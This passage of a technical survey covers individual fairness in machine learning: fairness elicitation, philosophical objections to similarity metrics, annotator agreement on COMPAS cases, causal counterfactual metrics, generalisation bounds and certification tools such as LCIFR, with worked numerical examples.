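People can also point out unfair treatment without specifying a metric. Gillen, Jung and colleagues (2018), in *Online Learning with an Unknown Fairness Metric*, imagine a regulator who "knows unfairness when he sees it". In each round, $k$ applicants arrive and the program gives each a probability of selection. The regulator then names every pair whose probabilities differ by more than the distance between the two applicants, without saying by how much. The program is never given the distance, but assumes it has the same matrix form as SenSR's metric.

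With $d$ features, the number of rounds with a violation larger than $\varepsilon$ is at most of the order of

$$k^2 d^2 \log(d/\varepsilon)$$

This limit stays the same however long the program runs. Over $T$ rounds, the reward it loses compared with the best fair policy grows roughly with $\sqrt{T}$, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. The early rounds could still go badly, because with five applicants and ten features, $k^2d^2$ alone is 2,500.

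*An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation* (Jung, Kearns and colleagues, 2019) collects the judgments before training. For each pair of people, A and B, a stakeholder chooses one of four answers: treat them the same, treat A at least as well as B, treat B at least as well as A, or no constraint. A metric can't represent the two middle answers, because a distance is the same in both directions. A stakeholder's answers don't have to be consistent, and stakeholders can contradict each other.

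Training then minimises errors while keeping the average violation within a limit. Suppose A has a 50% chance of a loan and B has 80%, and half the stakeholders want A treated at least as well as B. The gap is 0.3, so if the method tolerates gaps of up to 0.1, the excess is 0.2 and the pair counts as 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 in the average. Jung and colleagues prove that their algorithm comes close to the most accurate model within the limit, provided that a standard learning program can solve a weighted version of ordinary classification. They also prove that accuracy and the level of violations carry over to new people.

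*Metric-Free Individual Fairness in Online Learning* (Bechavod, Jung and Wu, 2022) requires the least from the regulator, who names one unfair pair per round, or none if there isn't one. The regulator's sense of similarity doesn't have to fit any formula and may even change between rounds. The tradeoff is a weaker guarantee, since the number of rounds with a violation can grow roughly with $\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ rounds. If applicants arrive at random, the average of all the models used is fair, with an extra tolerance of $T^{-1/4}$, on all but a share of pairs of order $T^{-1/4}$. Ignoring constants, both figures are 0.1 after 10,000 rounds, and halving them takes 160,000 rounds, in each of which someone would have to look for unfair pairs.

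SenSR and SenSeI couldn't run on flags alone. Their searches construct inputs that nobody has judged, and every step requires a measure of how far the input has moved and which directions don't add to that distance. Without a metric, a program could still penalise the model on the flagged pairs, much as counterfactual logit pairing does with swapped texts. But to search for a worse pair, it would have to generalise from the flags to unseen pairs, which amounts to learning a metric. Mukherjee and colleagues regard the methods of Gillen and Jung as combinations of metric learning and enforcement.

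### Is similarity already a moral judgment?

The methods so far treat similarity as something people can perceive and a program can record. Fleisher (2021), in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, objects that people must make moral judgments before they can judge similarity. Suppose two applicants differ only in that one spent three years caring for a sick parent. To decide whether they are comparable, an arbiter has to decide whether it is fair to hold those years against the carer. Individual fairness was supposed to answer that question, so it can't define fairness.

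Friedler and colleagues (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, argue that the moral choice lies in how to treat the gap between people's real traits (the construct space) and the recorded data (the observed space). *Fairness in Ranking* (2021) explains that individual fairness requires similar decisions for people who are close in the construct space. Nobody can observe that space, so any claim of fairness rests on an assumption about it. One such assumption, "what you see is what you get", is that the records are nearly accurate. Another, "we're all equal", is that the groups don't differ in their real traits.

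*Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) gives the example of a group whose members are much more likely to be arrested for the same crime. Suppose this adds two arrests to a typical member's record. A defendant from this group with four arrests is then comparable to a defendant from another group with two if the groups really behave alike, but not if the records are accurate. Under the first view, changing the group and adding two arrests adds no distance in SenSR's metric, while under the second, the extra arrests do add distance. The arrest records can't show which metric is right, because the two views disagree about whether those records are accurate.

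Dwork and colleagues concede much of this. They expected the metric to be society's best current approximation of who is comparable, and they designed their method to work with any metric, including a deliberately adjusted one. They note that some college admissions offices add points to the test scores of disadvantaged students. Making the metric public lets people see the moral choice behind it but doesn't resolve whether that choice is right.

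Fleisher also objects that for many tasks no metric can exist, because the relevant values have no common scale. Suppose applicant A resembles B in talent and C in need. An arbiter may be unable to say which of the two is closer to A, and may still be unable to say after B's talent moves slightly closer to A's. With a metric, either B or C is closer or they are exactly tied, and this small change would break the tie. An arbiter who has to answer Ilvento's question anyway may answer arbitrarily.

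Fleisher also warns that learned metrics can absorb people's implicit biases. As a partial check, Ilvento suggests asking the arbiter whether a sensitive attribute should matter to a particular judgment and, if not, having other arbiters judge the same case with the attribute removed or changed. This resembles the résumé experiment, with arbiters in place of employers. Fleisher concludes that individual fairness is one tool among several for reducing bias.

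### How much do people agree?

Mukherjee and colleagues assume that in many areas people agree about fairness more than they disagree. A metric can then encode the cases people agree on, and training can at least reduce the biases that everyone recognises. First names are their clearest example, since few people would defend a hiring model that ranks applicants higher for being named Emily rather than Lakisha.

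The evidence on criminal justice is less encouraging. Jung and colleagues trained models on 43 people's judgments about COMPAS defendants. They found that these people's ideas of fairness varied a great deal, as did how much those ideas conflicted with accurate prediction. Most of the conflict came from a small fraction of the constraints. The jurors in Wang and colleagues' study disagreed about bail even for defendants they had given the same risk rating. The table shows the share of defendants granted bail at each rating.

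| Juror's own risk rating | Average | Lowest juror | Highest juror |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely unlikely to reoffend | 99.6% | 96.8% | 100% |
| Unlikely | 96.6% | 77.9% | 100% |
| Neither | 84.7% | 50.0% | 100% |
| Likely | 43.1% | 0% | 95.6% |
| Extremely likely | 18.9% | 0% | 76.5% |

The jurors nearly all agreed about the safest defendants, which fits Mukherjee and colleagues' premise, but hardly at all about the riskier ones.

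Shah (2026), in *Elicited Adaptation*, asked the question that Wang and colleagues had left out. Ten annotators judged whether a risk tool should treat two COMPAS defendants similarly, for 500 pairs of African-American defendants and 500 pairs of white ones. Agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.549 for the African-American pairs and 0.512 for the white pairs. Kappa is 0 when people agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. If the answers were split evenly between yes and no, these values would mean two annotators gave the same answer for about three pairs in four. The profiles left out race, but the task's heading named the group, so the annotators could still take race into account.

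Shah then asked 30 black and 30 white respondents how large a difference in risk scores would be acceptable between defendants who were already considered similar. Kappa was lower, at 0.40 and 0.43. The black respondents accepted 42% of the differences and the white respondents 50%, but Shah does not claim a difference between the two populations. Each panel judged only defendants from its own group, so any difference could come from the defendants. The variation within each panel was clearer. For each respondent, Shah estimated the highest threshold below which that person accepted at least 90% of the differences. Even across the middle half of each panel, this threshold varied about fivefold, from 0.020 to 0.100 among the black respondents and from 0.035 to 0.178 among the white ones. Shah's materials don't include the individual answers, so other researchers can't check these figures.

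Building a metric means combining such answers into one set of distances. Shah used majority votes, so a pair that split the annotators six to four counted the same as a unanimous one. For small disagreements, Ilvento suggests taking the smallest distance that any arbiter gives, which protects every pair that any arbiter considers comparable. This can require larger changes to people's scores. In an example from Shah, four people have scores of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and comparable people's scores may differ by at most 1/6. Under one standard, the first two people are comparable, and so are the last two. Under another, only the middle two are. Either standard can be met by moving scores by 1/12, but meeting both means moving some of them by 1/4, because the comparable pairs form a chain from the lowest score to the highest. With $n$ people, meeting every standard at once can take up to $n-1$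 times as large a change as meeting the most demanding one alone.

When arbiters disagree strongly, Ilvento recommends that they discuss the case, and a system that never produced disagreement would worry her. She hopes that people will agree more easily about specific cases than about general principles. Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues argue in *What's Individual About Individual Fairness?* that any failure of individual fairness should produce finite evidence, and a disputed pair gives the arbiters something equally concrete to discuss. Ilvento leaves it to philosophy and public policy to decide who the arbiters should be and whether historically disadvantaged groups should choose some of them.

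All three sets of judgments concern COMPAS defendants, and criminal risk is probably one of the harder subjects to agree on. None of the studies measured agreement on easier cases, such as two résumés that differ only in the name. Mukherjee and colleagues' premise may well hold for such cases.

Even if people agree on some cases, a metric can't cover only those, because its matrix gives a distance to every pair. If people agree about names but not about zip codes, a metric that FACE learns from names still mostly counts differences in zip code as real differences between applicants.

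## Should changing a sensitive attribute also change what it causes?

Suppose a lender's model scores applicants by gender, job level and income. To find a woman comparable to a male applicant, a search can change only his gender. But if employers promote men faster, a woman with his abilities would probably have a lower job level and earn less, and she may be the better comparison. A metric learned from data or human judgments implies a choice between these two comparisons, often without anyone noticing. Some researchers make the choice explicit by building a causal model into the metric.

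### One man and two counterparts

Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Through the Lens of Structural Causal Models*, give a small example with gender, education and income. With job level in place of education, their equations are

$$J = G + U_J, \qquad I = G + 2J + U_I$$

Here $G$ is 1 for a man and 0 for a woman, and $J$ and $I$ are job level and income, on scales where the average woman is at 0. $U_J$ and $U_I$ cover everything else that affects a person's job level and income, and Ehyaei and colleagues think of them as talents. A set of equations like this is a *structural causal model*. In this one, being a man adds 1 to job level and 3 to income, and 2 of those 3 come from the higher job level.

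Take a man with $J = 1$ and $I = 1$. The equations give his female counterpart in three steps:

1. Work out his talents. They are $U_J = 1 - 1 = 0$ and $U_I = 1 - 1 - 2 = -2$.
2. Set $G$ to 0 and keep the talents.
3. Recalculate the rest, which gives $J = 0$ and $I = -2$.

This woman is his *counterfactual twin*, the person he would have been with a different sensitive attribute, according to the causal model. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) points out that such equations give a definite meaning to questions like "what if this person's race had been different?". *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017) proposed requiring that a model give the same prediction to a person and each of their twins.

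The table compares three rules the lender might use.

| Lender's score | The man | Woman with the same job and income | His twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| $I$ | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| $I - 3G$ | −2 | 1 | −2 |
| $I - 3J$ | −2 | −2 | −2 |

The first rule does not use gender and treats the twin much worse. The second treats the twins alike but would fail a résumé experiment, because two applications that differ only in gender get scores 3 points apart. The third passes both tests, but it simplifies to $U_I - U_J$, so it absurdly lowers people's scores for the talent that earned them a good job.

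### A metric built from causes

The causal metric of Ehyaei and colleagues ignores the sensitive attribute and measures how far apart two people's talents are. With the ordinary Euclidean distance this gives

$$d_x^2(x, x') = (U_J - U'_J)^2 + (U_I - U'_I)^2$$

Twins have the same talents, so the distance between them is zero. If a distance satisfies the triangle inequality, is zero between twins, and is always small when talents change only slightly, then it must depend on talents alone. The proof assumes an additive noise model, in which each variable is a function of its causes plus an independent unobserved term.

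The causal metric also measures ordinary changes differently. If the man had 0.05 more talent for jobs, his job level would be 1.05 and his income 1.1. Adding up the changes in his recorded features gives 0.15, which counts the same 0.05 difference three times. The causal metric counts it once.

In a linear example like this one, the metric still fits SenSR's matrix form:

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 & -1 \\ 1 & 5 & -2 \\ -1 & -2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

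The only direction it ignores is $(1, 1, 3)$, the change that gender causes in all three variables. The regression method that Yurochkin and colleagues used on Adult would miss this direction, as in the earlier example of the two tests. Its metric would still put the man and his twin 2.8 apart, hardly closer than the 3.2 under a metric that ignores only the gender column.

When the causal equations are curved, no single matrix will do, because each person's twin lies in a different direction.

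### How the search changes

The dual has the same form as SenSR's, except that each search now runs over twins and talents. Write $x_i^{a,\Delta}$ for the input that results from setting person $i$'s sensitive attribute to $a$, adding $\Delta$ to the talents and recalculating the rest. The worst-case loss is then

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0} \Big\{ \lambda \epsilon^p + \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^n \max_{a} \max_{\Delta} \big[\ell(x_i^{a,\Delta}, y_i) - \lambda \|\Delta\|^p \big] \Big\}$$

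where $p$ is the power to which the metric raises distances. (SenSR uses 2.) The program jumps to each twin for free and then pays for any change in talent. If the attribute has only a few values, it can simply try them all. Unlike SenSR's search, it then needs no step size for the sensitive directions.

For some models the search disappears altogether. Suppose the causal model and the lender's score are both linear, with weights $w_G$, $w_J$ and $w_I$, and $p = 1$. For several common losses, including the hinge loss used in support vector machines, the worst-case loss is exactly

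$$\text{average loss at each person's worst twin} \;+\; \epsilon L \sqrt{(w_J + 2w_I)^2 + w_I^2}$$

where $L$ is the steepest slope of the loss. Say the lender's score is just $I$, and the man's label is "approve". The hinge loss is $\max(0, 1 - \text{score})$, which is 0 for him and 3 for his twin. With $\epsilon = 0.05$ the second term is 0.11, so the worst-case loss is 3.11. A program can minimise this expression directly, like any other training loss.

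For curved causal models and losses, Ehyaei and colleagues estimate the worst-case loss for small budgets when $p$ is at least 2. Their formula adds $\epsilon$ times a term based on the steepest slope of the loss at any twin. The estimate can be too high because the twin with the steepest slope may have a low loss. Suppose one twin has a loss of 1 that small moves barely change, and another has a loss of 0.5 with a slope of 10. With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $p = 2$, the formula gives 1.1, but the true worst case is only about 1.005.

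### When researchers have to estimate the causal model

Nobody hands the lender the true equations. Ehyaei and colleagues bound the damage from estimating them with $n$ examples. For a fixed budget, the trained model's worst-case loss exceeds the best achievable one by at most about

$$\frac{C_1}{\sqrt{n}} + \frac{C_2}{n^{\eta}}$$

with high probability. The first term is ordinary sampling error. The second comes from the estimated metric, whose own error must shrink like $n^{-\eta}$. If $\eta$ is 1/4, halving this term takes 16 times as much data.

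The bound therefore assumes that the estimated metric converges to the true one. If the researchers drew an arrow the wrong way or left out a common cause, more data will only make them more certain of the wrong counterfactual twins. *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges With Causal Fairness* (2022) stresses that counterfactual fairness is defined relative to the true causal model, so researchers have to hope that their candidate models include one with the right counterfactuals.

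The way the data were collected can be enough to make this fail. Suppose the lender has records only for people with an income of at least 0. Women needed more talent than men to reach that income, so talent is no longer independent of gender in these records. If talent is normally distributed with variance 1, the average income gap in the records is about 1.6 instead of 3. Equations fitted to them would give the man's twin an income of −0.6 instead of the correct −2.

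### What the experiments found

Ehyaei and colleagues tested their method with logistic regression on two real datasets, Adult and COMPAS, and an artificial one. Sex was the sensitive attribute in both real datasets. They fitted linear causal equations to the real data, using graphs from earlier work. In the Adult graph, sex affects education and working hours but not marital status. In the COMPAS graph, it affects the number of prior offences. The table gives averages over 100 runs. The last two columns show the share of people whose predicted class differs for a twin, or for some input within a causal distance of 0.05.

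| Dataset and training | Accuracy | Differs for a twin | Differs within 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, ordinary | 79% | 2% | 5% |
| Adult, causal | 73% | 0% | 4% |
| COMPAS, ordinary | 68% | 22% | 26% |
| COMPAS, causal | 66% | 1% | 5% |
| Artificial, ordinary | 69% | 38% | 40% |
| Artificial, causal | 66% | 3% | 4% |

The COMPAS result is impressive because nearly all the differences between twins disappeared, while accuracy fell by two points. Ordinary adversarial training, which doesn't model causes, still left 16%.

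The Adult result is much weaker. There was little unfairness to remove, and removing it lowered accuracy by six points. Roughly 76% of the people in the full dataset earn $50,000 or less, so unless preprocessing changed that share, a model that predicts a low income for everyone would be perfectly fair and more accurate than the causal model.

The fairness columns also use the same fitted causal equations as the training. They show that the training does what it should if the equations are right, but they don't test the equations. Ehyaei and colleagues did not compare their method with SenSR or SenSeI, so we don't know how much the causal metric adds to a projection.

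### What each search can miss

A search could stay close to the person, as in ordinary adversarial training. It could instead try only the twins, or inputs close to any of the twins. In the lender example, with changes in talent of up to 0.05, these searches lead to different verdicts on the same man.

| The lender approves | Close to the man | Twin only | Close to the man or his twin |
|---|---|---|---|
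| anyone with an income of at least 0 | misses | finds | finds |
| men from 1, women from −2 | finds | misses | finds |
| men from 0, women from −2.05 | misses | misses | finds |
| men from 2, women from −1 | misses | misses | misses |

Under the first rule, the lender approves the man and rejects his twin, but a search that stays close to him doesn't reach her. Under the second, it approves both but would reject either of them if they had slightly less talent. The third rule is stricter towards women once the effect of gender is taken out. The man is well above his cut-off, but his twin is just above hers, so a woman with 0.05 less talent for jobs than the twin would be rejected. A search over twins alone would detect this stricter treatment only through other applicants, whose talent falls between the two cut-offs.

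Ehyaei, Mohammadi and colleagues (2023) prove the general version in *Causal Adversarial Perturbations for Individual Fairness and Robustness in Heterogeneous Data Spaces*. A model that is fair around every twin is also fair between twins and robust near each person, but neither of those properties implies the first. They trained neural networks with a penalty on the loss at the worst twin and on sharp changes near the person. On Adult, the share of people whose prediction differed for a twin fell from 18% to 3%, and accuracy fell from 80% to 78%. On COMPAS, the share fell from 17% to 1%, and accuracy fell from 68% to 63%. Training directly on the worst input around the twins worked far less well and left the share on Adult at 18%, so searching a larger range doesn't help much if the optimisation fails.

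The last rule in the table is perfectly fair by the causal metric, because its two cut-offs differ by exactly the 3 points that the equations attribute to gender. Yet the lender rejects this man and approves a woman with the same job and income. None of the three searches reaches her, because she is 1.4 away from him under the causal metric. Anyone who wants to rule out this kind of treatment must also test the simple swap.

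### Can anyone separate sex from its effects?

Calculating a twin involves setting gender to a new value and leaving the equations unchanged. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, argue that this step makes no sense for sex and race. The step relies on *modularity*, the assumption that each mechanism in a causal model can change without affecting the others.

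Their clearest example is religion. Attending Sunday Mass and believing in papal infallibility are part of what Catholicism is, just as two hydrogen atoms are part of a water molecule. A diagram in which being Catholic causes these things would treat parts of the religion as its effects. We can easily imagine one Catholic who skips Mass, but if all Catholics went to Saturday services at a temple instead, the word "Catholic" would mean something else, and we would have no reason to expect the religion it then described to have the same effects.

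Hu and Kohler-Hausmann apply this to graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female ones, but the gap vanished within departments. The overall gap arose because women applied more often to departments with few places per applicant. A standard causal analysis separates the direct effect of sex on admission from its indirect effect through the choice of department. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that the association of mathematics with men is part of what it means to be a man or a woman in this society. Without such associations, they argue, only a bodily feature remains. Discrimination by that feature alone would be irrational or mean, but it would lack what makes sex discrimination a distinctive wrong.

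If they are right, the man in the example has no twin, because gender doesn't exist apart from things like job level, so the program can't change it alone. Avoiding causal models doesn't get around the problem. They see the same mistake in talk of "proxies" for sex and in most interpretations of audit studies, such as the résumé experiment. They propose replacing causal diagrams with diagrams of what makes up a social category, so that people can argue about which ways of acting on it are wrong.

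*Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) accepts that race is made up of other features but argues that causal models can still be used. It treats race as a high-level summary of lower-level features, much as temperature summarises the motion of molecules. Modellers must state which features make up race, and can then isolate its effect. Others can dispute that list on moral or factual grounds, and a different list can lead to a different conclusion about when discrimination has occurred.

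*A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024) drops modularity and uses backtracking counterfactuals. These keep every causal law intact and attribute a change in the sensitive attribute to different background circumstances.

Both replies seem to answer the charge that the calculation is meaningless, but neither settles which woman the lender should compare the man with. If job level is on the list of features that make up gender, the search should change it. If it isn't, whether to change it still depends on the causal equations. The replies usefully make the disagreement visible, but training still requires a single answer.

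### Training without an agreed graph

Changing only the sensitive attribute gives the same counterparts as a causal graph in which the attribute affects nothing else. Few people would defend that graph for gender and income, so changing only the attribute isn't a neutral way to handle disagreement about the causal graph.

A more cautious option needs only part of the graph. *Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph* (2022) restates a result from the original work on counterfactual fairness, that a prediction is fair if it uses only features that the sensitive attribute doesn't influence, directly or indirectly. People who disagree about the exact equations may still agree that sex doesn't affect age or country of birth, but a lender can't predict much from those. The condition is also stricter than necessary, since the score $I - 3G$ uses income and still treats twins alike.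 However, finding the coefficient 3 requires the equations.

If there are only a few rival causal graphs, the search can try the twins from each one. The model then has to be fair under every graph at once, which in the lender example led to the score that penalizes talent.

The remaining option is to learn the causal metric without a graph. Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2023), in *Causal Fair Metric*, show that data on the features can't guarantee this, even if it includes experiments. For example, suppose men's incomes are $3 + U$ and women's are $U$, where $U$ follows a normal distribution around 0. If men's incomes were $3 - U$ instead, every average and every experiment on the population would give the same result. But a man with an income of 4 has a twin with an income of 1 in the first case and −1 in the second.

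They therefore learn the metric from pairs or triples of people labeled by who is close to whom, and find that building the structure of a causal metric into the learning network helps. Whoever provides the labels must then decide whether this man is closer to the woman with his job or to the woman with his talents.

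## Can anyone be sure that no worse pair remains?

Suppose a company has chosen a metric and trained its hiring model with SenSeI. It runs the search on 10,000 past applications and finds that the probability of an interview changes by 0.01 on average. This figure could be too low because the sample happens to contain few of the applicants whom the model treats badly, or because the search stopped at counterparts that aren't the worst ones. More data reduces the first problem but not the second, which takes a different kind of proof to rule out.

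### From the sample to the population

Yurochkin and colleagues bound the sampling error for all models of a given type at once, so the bound also covers a model trained on the same data. Let $\delta_n$ be the largest difference, over all these models, between two worst-case losses. One uses the $n$ examples and the learned metric, and the other uses the whole population and the exact metric. With probability at least $1-t$,

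$$\delta_n \le \frac{48\,C}{\sqrt n} + \frac{48 L D^2}{\sqrt{n\epsilon}} + \frac{L\,\delta_c D^2}{\sqrt{\epsilon}} + M\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/t)}{2n}}$$

Here $M$ is the largest possible loss, $D$ is the largest distance between two inputs, and $L$ limits how much the loss can change per unit of fair distance. This $L$ may be much larger than the one in Dwork and colleagues' inequality. The last column of the table assumes $L = D = M = 1$, $\epsilon = 0.05$, and 45,000 examples, about as many as in Adult.

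| Term | Source of the error | Size |
|---|---|---|
| $48C/\sqrt n$ | the variety of loss functions this type of model can produce, measured by $C$ | depends on the model |
| $48LD^2/\sqrt{n\epsilon}$ | the price of movement, which also has to come from the sample | 1.01 |
| $L\delta_c D^2/\sqrt\epsilon$ | mistakes in the metric | 0.45 if $\delta_c = 0.1$ |
| $M\sqrt{\log(2/t)/2n}$ | the chance of an unusual sample | 0.006 if $t = 0.05$ |

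The second term alone makes the bound useless here, because two losses between 0 and 1 can't differ by more than 1. Reducing that term to 0.1 would take 4.6 million examples. The real error is probably much smaller, since the formula has to hold even for the worst-case model and population.

The metric term is the only one that doesn't shrink as $n$ grows. The error in any squared distance is at most $\delta_c D^2$, and the penalty per unit of squared distance never exceeds $L/\sqrt\epsilon$, so a wrong metric can change a search's result by at most the product of these two bounds. For metrics in matrix form, $\delta_c$ is at most the distance between the learned and exact matrices. Mukherjee and colleagues' theorem about FACE also bounds this distance. If FACE gets one direction completely wrong, the distance is 1 and the metric term can reach 4.5, however much audit data is used.

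A small budget makes this worse. Suppose the metric wrongly assigns a distance of 0.1 to changing "husband" to "wife", when the distance should be zero. The search can then make this change for half the applicants with a budget of 0.05, but for only one in a hundred with a budget of 0.001.

The theorem also makes an assumption that fits SenSR badly. It requires the loss to change by at most $L$ per unit of fair distance. If the metric completely ignores a direction, inputs that differ only in that direction are at distance zero, so their losses must be equal. The hiring model from the worked example violates this assumption for every $L$, because flipping $s$ raises the loss from 0.079 to 0.974 at zero distance. Giving $s$ a weight of 0.0001 in the matrix would satisfy the assumption for this flip, but only with an $L$ of about 45, which multiplies the second and third terms by 45. Yurochkin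 and colleagues call the assumption standard, and it is reasonable for distances that count every direction.

SenSR also provably trains a fair model if one exists. If some model of the given type has a worst-case loss of at most $\delta^*$ in the population, an auditor can raise the trained model's average loss by at most $\delta^* + 2\delta_n$. In the example of the biased recruiter, no model has a worst-case loss below about 0.65, so this guarantee is weak where people would particularly want it.

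Yurochkin and Sun prove a similar bound for SenSeI. If $\hat R(h)$ is the unfairness measured on the sample, then with probability at least $1-t$, for every model of the given type,

$$|\hat R(h) - R(h)| \le \frac{48\,\big(J + D_x D_y/\epsilon\big)}{\sqrt n} + D_y\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/t)}{2n}}$$

where $J$ again measures the variety of models, and $D_x$ and $D_y$ are the largest distances between inputs and between outputs. This version doesn't need the assumption about $L$, so it allows metrics with free directions. It has no term for a wrong metric, because it takes the metric as given. By the reasoning used for SenSR, a wrong metric would add up to $D_y/\epsilon$ times the largest mistake in a distance.

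Yurochkin and Sun conclude that a practitioner can certify a model by computing $\hat R(h)$. But with $D_x = D_y = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.05$, reducing the term containing $D_xD_y/\epsilon$ to 0.1 would take 92 million examples. Testing on a fresh sample needs far fewer. If the company fixes the model and $\lambda$ before it draws 10,000 new applications, standard statistics give a margin of about 0.012 at 95% confidence. Adding this margin to $\lambda\epsilon$ and the average result of the searches gives an upper limit on $R(h)$, provided that every search found its true maximum.

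### Every pair or almost every pair

The original inequality of Dwork and colleagues covers every pair of people. Rothblum and Yona show that this exact condition doesn't generalize from a sample to the population. A model can satisfy it for everyone in the training data and still discriminate against a small group that the data doesn't include.

They therefore allow a few exceptions. A model $h$ is $(\alpha,\gamma)$-approximately metric-fair if

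$$P\big(|h(x) - h(x')| > d_x(x,x') + \gamma\big) \le \alpha$$

for two people $x$ and $x'$ drawn at random. With $\alpha = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.05$, at most 1% of pairs may get probabilities that differ by more than their distance plus five percentage points. To measure this on a sample, an auditor can match people into separate pairs, so that each person appears once and the pairs are independent. Rothblum and Yona prove that a model that passes on a large enough sample also passes in the population, with slightly larger values of $\alpha$ and $\gamma$. Halving both of these margins takes 16 times as many people.

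The exact condition can also make learning infeasible. In the proof, the correct label depends on a single feature, so learning is trivial without the fairness condition. One metric puts everyone at distance 1 from everyone else, which allows the perfect model. Another gives each person a hidden counterpart at distance 0 with the opposite label, so a perfectly fair model must be wrong about half the time. Under a standard assumption from cryptography, no program can tell the two metrics apart in reasonable time, even with a full description of the metric. Any program that runs in reasonable time and must always produce a perfectly fair model will therefore produce a nearly useless one under either metric.

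The approximate condition removes the difficulty, but it can miss unfair treatment of rare pairs. With 20 yes-or-no features there are about a million possible people, and two people drawn at random are hidden counterparts about once in a million draws. The perfectly accurate model treats all of these counterparts in opposite ways and still passes with $\alpha = 0.00001$. Rothblum and Yona acknowledge that their guarantee doesn't protect single individuals or very small groups. SenSR and SenSeI construct the counterpart instead of relying on random draws, so they could catch such a model if their search got that far.

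### From the pair found to the worst pair

The worst pair a search finds gives only a lower bound on the worst that exists, so a search can prove that a model is unfair but not that it is fair. Anyone can confirm the unfairness by feeding both inputs into the model and comparing the outputs.

SenSR's metric adds no curvature along the sensitive directions, so a search there may have several peaks. Sinha and colleagues suggest computing the second derivatives of the loss at each training example as an approximate check. In the worked example, the second derivative along $s$ is 0.16 for the invited applicant, and there is no penalty to cancel it.

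An obvious repair is to give $s$ a small weight $w$ in the metric. The product $\lambda w$ has to be at least 0.28 to outweigh the curvature of the loss everywhere along $s$. At 0.28, the penalty for flipping $s$ is 1.12, but flipping it raises the loss by only 0.90. With merit held fixed, the search would move $s$ from 1 to about 0.7 and find a loss of 0.12 instead of 0.97. Changing $\lambda$ doesn't help, because only the product matters. In this example, the repair guarantees that the search reaches its peak, but the loss there is too small to reveal the discrimination.

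Verification avoids the problem by calculating limits that no counterpart can exceed. The simplest method passes a range of inputs through the network at once. Suppose merit is 0.5 and $s$ lies between −1 and 1. A hidden unit that adds the two and replaces negative results with zero gives a value between 0 and 1.5. Limits calculated this way always hold, but they are often too wide. If the next layer takes this unit's value and subtracts that of a second unit that computes the same thing, the true result is always 0, but a program that tracks only ranges gets −1.5 to 1.5.

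In *Certification of Distributional Individual Fairness*, Wicker, Piratla and Weller (2023) use this method to certify fairness around one person. They enclose everyone within a given fair distance in a box, with a lowest and highest value for each feature, and calculate a range that contains every output for the box. This takes about as long as making two predictions. A gradient search inside the box gives a lower bound on the worst-case change. If the search finds a change of 0.05 and the range allows one of 0.30, the true worst case is between the two.

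The box suits some metrics much better than others. If the metric almost ignores a direction, the box becomes very long in every feature that direction involves. If the metric ignores the direction completely, the box is unbounded in those features, except where the features themselves have limits. In the earlier example of the two tests, the metric ignored the direction $(1, -0.8)$, so the box would contain every possible combination of scores. In word embeddings, a sensitive direction usually involves nearly all 300 numbers.

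Exact methods don't have this weakness. They describe the network and the set of comparable people as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. A solver then finds the true maximum. But the time needed can grow exponentially with the size of the network. According to Wicker and colleagues, training a network with only 32 hidden units under such a guarantee took up to 12 hours on a machine with several GPUs. Vidal and Ferry report that the best solvers have become a thousand to a million times faster since the early 2000s, partly because of better hardware, so the size of network that exact methods can handle is growing.

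### Certificates for one person at a time

Ruoss, Balunović and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Certified Individually Fair Representations*, divide the work among three parties. A regulator writes a rule that states who counts as similar. For example, two people are similar if all their categorical features except race are equal and each numerical feature differs by at most a small amount. A data producer turns each person's record into a short list of numbers, called a representation. A data consumer, such as a team that builds a credit model, sees only the representations. Their tool, LCIFR, works like this:

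1. The producer trains a network to place similar people close together. As in SenSR, a gradient search looks for the similar person whose representation is furthest away, and the training step corrects the network there.
2. For each person, an exact solver computes the largest distance $r$ between their representation and that of anyone similar.
3. The consumer trains a classifier that resists changes of a chosen size in the representation.
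4. A solver checks that the classifier gives the same answer everywhere within $r$ of the person's representation. If it does, everyone similar to this person gets the same decision.

If the gradient search in step 1 fails, no certificate becomes false, because the later steps don't rely on the search. The failure only makes $r$ larger and certificates harder to get.

Some people who are treated fairly get no certificate. Suppose a representation is a single number, a person is at 0.40, and everyone similar lies between 0.32 and 0.43. The largest distance is 0.08, so the consumer has to check that far in both directions, from 0.32 to 0.48. If the classifier's cut-off is 0.45, the check fails, even though all the similar people are on the same side of the cut-off as the person. The share of people with a certificate is therefore a lower bound on the share who are treated fairly.

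The table compares LCIFR with the same networks trained without the fairness part. "Categories" means a rule about categorical features only, and "both" means a rule that also allows small numerical differences. The times are averages over all the rules tested.

| Dataset | Certified, categories | Certified, both | Accuracy, both | Seconds per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 79.9% → 100% | 47.5% → 97.6% | 83.3% → 81.3% | 0.29 |
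| COMPAS | 90.9% → 100% | 30.9% → 75.6% | 65.6% → 63.7% | 0.35 |
| Crime | 78.3% → 100% | 6.2% → 63.3% | 84.4% → 81.5% | 1.23 |
| German Credit | 88.5% → 100% | 68.0% → 95.5% | 76.0% → 70.0% | 0.28 |
| Health | 64.1% → 99.8% | 24.7% → 97.3% | 80.7% → 80.7% | 0.68 |
| Law School | 25.6% → 51.1% | 11.6% → 28.9% | 84.4% → 84.5% | 0.02 |

These gains are large and apply to people the networks had not seen in training. Law School lags because Ruoss and colleagues gave fairness a weight of only 0.1 there, against 1 or 10 elsewhere. The networks were tiny, usually with one hidden layer of 20 units followed by a logistic regression.

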